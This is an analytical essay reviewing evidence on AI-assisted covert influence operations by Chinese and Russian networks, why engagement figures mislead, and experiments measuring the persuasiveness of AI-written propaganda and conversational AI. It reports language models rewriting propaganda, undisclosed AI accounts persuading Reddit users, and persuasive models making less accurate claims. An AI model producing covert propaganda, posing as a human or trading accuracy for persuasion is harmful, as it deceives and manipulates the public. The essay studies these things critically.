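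The researchers found that operators had handed much of their writing, translation and persona creation to AI, which increased their speed and scale. Quality stayed low, however, and the researchers repeatedly saw broken text, stiff video presenters and AI profile pictures that still had the generator's watermark. Organic reach, meaning unpaid reach among real users, also stayed limited. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy called the earlier expectations "largely overstated".

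Their method supports the claim about quality better than the claim about reach, because anyone can see evidence of quality such as a watermark. For reach, they relied on public engagement figures. They had no single measure that applied to all nine cases, and they did not compare the cases with similar operations that didn't use AI. They described their sample as representative of documented operations, and it could not support a broader claim.

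Falsos Amigos is the clearest Chinese example of a large network that a few people could plausibly run with AI. Graphika exposed it in August 2025 and judged that it was very likely based in China. Its 11 websites and 16 social media accounts republished articles from the state broadcaster CGTN in English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese and other languages without naming the source. The operators used AI to write summaries, help with translations and make logos. An image address in one site's code suggested that they had asked OpenAI's DALL-E for a "vibrant and sleek" news design. But the summaries were flowery and full of emojis, and some thumbnails still carried the CGTN logo, which revealed the source the operators were trying to hide.

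CopyCop, the Russian network, is much larger. Since 2023 its operators have used language models to copy, translate and slant articles from real news outlets, and they set up more than 200 websites in 2025 alone. Many pose as local papers or political organisations in the United States, France and Canada, and others pose as fact-checkers writing in Turkish, Ukrainian or Swahili. Several sites ran nearly identical headlines, and some articles still contained the instructions given to the AI. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy connect the operation to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow and to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

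They also say that CopyCop's posts received minimal engagement, yet they cite a finding by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, that the operation had already achieved very high visibility. These claims can both be right. The VIGINUM report covers Storm-1516, a Russian operation that overlaps with CopyCop, so its finding may not be about the websites alone. And a false story that gets no response on a fake news site can still reach many people if someone with real followers repeats it, but counting likes on CopyCop's own posts would miss that engagement. High visibility also doesn't show whether anyone believed the stories.

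### Why view counts mislead

Shadow Play's figures are by far the largest in Graphika's sample. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute exposed this network of at least 30 YouTube channels in 2023. By then, the channels had published more than 4,500 videos with AI voiceovers on themes such as China's technological lead over the United States, and had drawn 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still concluded that the channels had failed to win organic engagement, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

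This isn't conclusive either, because many people watch YouTube without commenting. Some of the 120 million views may well be real, but outsiders can't tell how many. By contrast, researchers found that Operation Overload, a pro-Russia campaign that uses AI voices to impersonate journalists and officials, drew little response of any kind outside its own echo chamber.

Views are also cheap to buy. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, tested this for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence with non-political posts. They used fake advertising accounts to buy €130 of advertisements across five platforms, and got 206,234 views and 200 likes. (The centre's total of €252 also covers 17,442 fake comments on the same advertisements.) The platforms' own advertising systems delivered these views, so many of the viewers were probably real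 people, but they hadn't gone looking for the posts, and only about one view in a thousand led to a like. Bot views were even cheaper, at €10 for 156,000 on X.

Likes and comments can be fake too. In the main part of the test, about 30,000 inauthentic accounts supplied comments, likes, shares and views for 126 posts. Four weeks later, 84% of the fake engagement on Instagram and 43% of that on X remained. Because operators can inflate all of these figures cheaply, researchers can usually learn more from a very low count than from a high one.

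### The 200,000 accounts on X

DiResta's rule for such cases is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." Her main example is from October 2022, when Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Twitter had connected three of them to China and three to Iran. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had no likes, though the most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements. ChatGPT was not yet public, so these networks were struggling to find an audience before the current generation of AI tools, and evidently not because they lacked text to post.

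In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Around 200 of them had posted about AI and energy policy in a way that X said "could manipulate a legitimate debate". Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported the announcement, but its headline is a strong conclusion to draw from 200 accounts. X didn't say how many people had seen the posts from those 200 accounts or what the rest had been doing.

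TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* describes a partial check by Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University and told Business Insider what he found. Linvill searched Clemson's stored data from suspended X accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with zero engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. He also connected the posts to the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign that OpenAI had exposed in June.

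"No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. His data don't quite support this, because one hashtag doesn't cover all 200 accounts and a post without likes may still have had a few readers. But he is surely right that the audience was tiny. Far more people heard about the campaign from X's own announcement, which had 3.2 million views, than from the accounts that ran it.

### Would anyone notice a good operation?

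All of this evidence comes from operations that somebody caught. A skilled operator would leave out the watermarks and the Chinese file names, so researchers may be studying only failed operations and wrongly concluding that the others fail too.

For *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, Two Six Technologies trained machine learning models to detect inauthentic pro-China and pro-Russia accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026, whether or not they belonged to a known network. It found that operators had improved. They halved their number of posts, used more images, and posted at a slower, more human pace. More of the pro-Russia accounts also went quiet for a long stretch each day, as if their owners were asleep. This partly contradicts *Cheap Tricks*, which describes ever more slop, but it supports the finding that reach is low, since the typical account still received just one engagement for every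 3 to 50 posts.

About 15 pro-Russia accounts each year were exceptions, with tens of thousands of followers and an average of 17 to 22 engagements per post, many of them real. The study also can't settle the objection, because Two Six Technologies left out the "deep cover" accounts that a careful operator would build, which post only about another country's politics and never mention China, Russia or Ukraine.

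Likes are also a poor measure of reach for accounts that reply to other people's posts, because a reply can get no likes and still be read by everyone who scrolls through the thread. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, found at least 686 accounts that used language models to write replies under real people's posts about US elections, though nobody has shown that a state ran them. Cyabra, a company that contributed to the NATO centre's study, says that newer fake accounts increasingly reply to posts by journalists and influencers. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, it classed 22% of 3,622 profiles in the online discussion as inauthentic. That figure measures the accounts' presence, not their reach, and Cyabra sells detection of such accounts. But if the trend is real, low like counts are weaker evidence of low reach than they were in 2022.

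A network called Green Cicada is the closest match outsiders have found to GoLaxy's sales pitch. CyberCX (2024), an Australian security company, identified at least 5,000 X accounts controlled by a Chinese-language model. Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) reported in *A New Brood* that the network had returned, with accounts posing as Australians, Americans and Filipinos. So contractors' sales material is not the only evidence that automated persona networks exist. Researchers detected Green Cicada partly because the structure of its posts looked machine-made, a flaw that a better model might avoid.

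There are two decent replies to the objection. First, some of the evidence doesn't depend on outsiders spotting bad writing. Platforms could find the 2022 networks through technical signals, which would expose a fluent operator as easily as a clumsy one, and most of those networks' tweets still got no likes. The Chinese police user's private figures for the "cyber special operations" were also poor. Second, mass persuasion is hard to hide because the millions of people it reaches all have a chance to notice it. This reply is weaker for campaigns that target a small group or use private messages. On balance, a large and successful covert campaign on public social media looks unlikely but not impossible, and there is very little evidence about small ones.

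Better data could narrow the disagreement over whether these operations work, but platforms now share less of it. By early 2024 X had largely withdrawn from companies' arrangements for exchanging leads, according to DiResta, and the Stanford Internet Observatory found 81 China-linked accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them. The Observatory has since shut down under political pressure. Without fresh datasets, people who suspect hidden successes can't document one, and people who think the operations fail must rely on samples from before ChatGPT. In 2019, when Twitter found a network of roughly 200,000 accounts targeting the Hong Kong protests, it published the 936 most active. DFRLab's *Twitter’s Hong Kong Archives* (2019) drew on that data to show that the operation had used commercial bots. In 2026 X reported a network of the same size but released only a few screenshots.

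## Whether AI-written propaganda changes minds in experiments and surveys

Engagement counts can't show whether a post changed anyone's mind. A like may come from someone who already agreed, and people can change their minds without reacting to the post. Survey experiments measure the change directly. Researchers randomly choose who sees a message, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the choice is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers is probably due to the message.

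These experiments are unrealistic in that researchers pay people to read the message and usually ask them about it minutes later. On a real platform, most of those people would never have come across the message, and others would have scrolled past it. An experiment can therefore estimate the effect on a reader, but not how many readers an operation would get.

### From GPT-3 to a working propaganda site

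*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. (The lead author is Josh Goldstein of Georgetown, not Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt.) The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia, on subjects such as US drone strikes and sanctions on Syria. For each subject, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the original article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and generated three new articles. In December 2021, 8,221 US adults each read articles on two of the subjects and gave their opinions on the other four without reading about them.

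Agreement with the propagandists' main claim was 24.4% among people who had read nothing on the subject, 47.4% among readers of the original propaganda, and 43.5% among readers of GPT-3's versions. Agreement among GPT-3's readers rose to 45.6% when the researchers dropped two of the 18 generated articles for missing the point, and to 46.4% when they instead wrote GPT-3's instructions in better English. Neither figure differed significantly from that for the original propaganda.

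The researchers also reached 52.7% by combining the better instructions with the most persuasive of the three articles on each subject. But they picked those articles after seeing the survey results, and some probably scored highest by chance. A propagandist could pick articles this way only by running similar tests.

These are large effects for articles of about 300 words or less. The choice of topics probably explains part of their size. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the US–Mexico border wall, and few Americans are likely to have had a settled opinion about that.

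In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a real Russian influence operation as it adopted AI. The operation ran DCWeekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT and swapped in their own site's name. From 20 September, they used GPT-3 to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because the wording stopped matching anything else online, and because one article from that day carried a note naming the model.

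The researchers compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. That comparison leaves out the two months just before the switch, when output had slowed, because including them would have exaggerated the increase. The researchers can't rule out that something else inside the operation changed at the same time.

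To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of that mix, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article spreads over more of them. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows only that individual articles became more mixed, since a site could cover all 28 topics in single-topic articles and still score zero. The wider set of outlets the operators copied from is better evidence that the site's range grew. Using a separate classifier, the researchers also found more coverage of guns and crime, even after allowing for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

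To measure persuasiveness, the study had 880 US adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn at random from ten published before the switch to AI and ten published after. Both sets clearly raised agreement with their main claims. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible. With only twenty articles on one subject, the study could have missed a modest change in either direction. The operators more than doubled their output with no detectable loss of quality, though the copied articles they started from were not a high standard to match.

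Wack and colleagues think most of these articles were there to make DCWeekly look like a real news outlet. The site's invented stories mattered more. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts. The experiment did not test whether the other articles made that story easier to believe.

### How much personalisation adds

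GoLaxy promised to tailor propaganda to the person receiving it. The largest test of that idea is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no such conversation. (The effects are points on that scale, so they aren't comparable with Goldstein's percentages of people who agree.)

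The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it. In the other two, they trained models on that information plus nine personal details, such as age, gender and party. The table compares the average gain from personalisation with the gains from other changes.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
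| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that the effect was 8.5 points without personalisation, so personalising added about 5% to it. No method of personalisation added more than one point. This weakens GoLaxy's pitch, because the information on participants was at least as detailed as the profiles GoLaxy's team was building of Hong Kong users.

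The reply-picking method looks more useful to a covert operator. It raised a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. But to train the second model, the researchers needed 56,283 conversations in which opinion change had been measured, and the GoLaxy scripts contain no such data.

Most of the changes that made the models more persuasive worked by getting them to make more checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of added persuasion. The claims also tended to become less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have helped, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

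Other research on tailoring is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies in which messages matched to people's personality or values beat generic ones, alongside large studies that found little benefit. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals written for the recipient's demographic group raised more money than generic appeals in one of two studies. Appeals written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both, which is a risk for an operator who has to guess who is behind an account.

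In the test closest to GoLaxy's plan, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts in a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In one condition, a model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, and other models used this to write a reply. Posters credited 18% of these personalised replies with changing their view, compared with 17% of generic AI replies and 3% of comments by ordinary users. The study covered 478 posts, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from personalisation. The forum's users never voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments. But the posters had asked for counterarguments, which few targets of a propaganda campaign do.

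All these studies test whether personal data improves the wording of a message. An operator can also use such data to decide whom to contact or to find out where a critic's relatives live, and the small gains from tailored wording are weak evidence about how useful the data is for either purpose.

### Newer models and longer follow-ups

In 2026 a partly overlapping team compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The four experiments had 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In text conversations about UK policy, elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and professional canvassers by 6.9. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to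 Save the Children, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more text in less time. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

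A covert persona would face much the same limit, because an account that replies with 300 words in under a second doesn't look human. Slower, shorter replies would lose most of the AI's advantage, but the persona would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, and an operator could run many such conversations at once. So AI could help a covert campaign a great deal by making good persuaders cheap, even if each persona was no better than a skilled person.

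The effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, the researchers found no remaining effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. They also doubt that many people outside a paid study would sit through conversations like the ones they tested, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

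In the 2025 experiments, reading a 200-word AI message moved people's opinions by 6.1 or 6.9 points, depending on the model, and conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive. The networks that researchers have tracked mostly post articles, memes and short comments rather than hold conversations, so the figures for reading a message are the better guide to their effect, though they apply only to people who read the posts.

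### Many voices and repeated messages

A network of personas might persuade people in ways that a single message can't. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that coordinated AI agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate the appearance of consensus. In an older psychology experiment cited in *Is Two Better than One?* (2019), three strong arguments persuaded people more when they came from three different people than when they all came from one. The result reversed with weak arguments, so spreading low-quality content across several personas could make it less persuasive. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* notes that people tend to find a claim truer once they have heard it several times, and AI can reword a claim for each account that repeats it.

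There is much less evidence on how real audiences respond to such networks. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that simulates whole campaigns. It can show how messages might travel, but it involves no human participants. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still listed when these networks become influential as a question for future research.

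The effect of repeating messages over weeks or months is especially hard to test. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. They also estimated that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect the accumulated effect of several messages. This is probably the best reason to think that single-message experiments understate what a persistent campaign could do.

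### Real audiences in the United States and Taiwan

The best study of a real campaign's audience predates generative AI. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. From this sample, they estimated that at least 32 million Americans could have seen posts from the Russian accounts.

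Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures. Strong Republicans, who mostly supported Donald Trump already, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most of the Russian posts reached users through retweets by ordinary accounts, which fits OpenAI's later finding that views depended on whether an account already had followers.

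The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's opinions, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. Their central estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% range from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards. The study didn't assign exposure at random, so it can't establish cause and effect, and it covers only Twitter. The range is also consistent with a small effect. A shift of 0.78 points towards Trump would be roughly 400,000 of the 51 million or so Americans then on Twitter, though a shift that large is unlikely because exposure was concentrated among committed Republicans.

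Doublethink Lab commissioned a telephone survey of about 1,500 people in Taiwan from 1 to 10 January 2024, just before the presidential election, and asked whether they believed narratives that the group had seen Beijing promote. *How Taiwan Should Combat China's Information War* (Niven, 2024) reports that majorities of voters for both main opposition parties accepted a set of claims about the United States, including that it wants to exploit Taiwan. Majorities also believed that the government had given the public substandard vaccines. Beijing had much less success in improving its own image, since fewer than 10% of people in Taiwan considered China trustworthy.

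Niven, who works at Doublethink Lab, goes further and writes that campaigns about government corruption had "tangible effects on voting behavior." His evidence is that voters who left the ruling party most often named the vaccine story as the issue that changed their minds. A poll can't establish that a Chinese operation caused them to switch. The survey recorded what people believed at one moment, not what they had seen or previously believed. Opposition supporters had their own reasons to think badly of the government, and some people who had already decided to switch may have used the vaccine story to justify it.

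Niven also says that Beijing increasingly lets local allies start stories and then amplifies them. If so, many Taiwanese would have heard these claims with no Chinese involvement, and a poll can't show which source they heard them from. In a later Doublethink Lab survey, frequent TikTok users were more likely to hold views in line with Beijing's, according to Focus Taiwan's *Frequent Taiwanese TikTok users more likely to hold pro-China views* (2025), but people with those views may like TikTok more. To tell whether propaganda changed people's views, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and record what they saw, as Eady and colleagues did.

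### Multiplying reach by persuasion

The large effects in experiments and the weak results in the field are compatible, because the number of people a campaign persuades is the number it reaches multiplied by the share of them it persuades. The figures below illustrate this and don't describe any real operation. The 19.1% is the rise in agreement among GPT-3's readers in Goldstein's experiment, and the 0.7% is an effect on vote choice that Eady and colleagues cite from research on campaign advertising.

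| Imaginary campaign | Real people reached | Share persuaded | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny reach, laboratory effect | 1,000 | 19.1% | 191 |
| Tiny reach, twice the laboratory effect | 1,000 | 38.2% | 382 |
| Wide reach, advertising effect | 10,000,000 | 0.7% | 70,000 |

Making the small campaign twice as persuasive would win over 191 more people. Even if it persuaded all 1,000 of its readers, that would be far fewer people than the weak message wins over with its wide audience. In an electorate of 100 million, no survey could detect 191 changed minds. The 70,000 would be 0.07% of voters, which a study the size of Eady's would also miss. So a message can persuade many of its readers without the campaign having a visible effect, and a finding of no effect in the field doesn't prove that nobody changed their mind.

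*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Better writing alone would therefore not have done much for networks that already struggled to find readers.

Reaching people also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of exposure, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This saving is much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages. These calculations don't apply to the harassment of individual dissidents, which only has to reach the person targeted.
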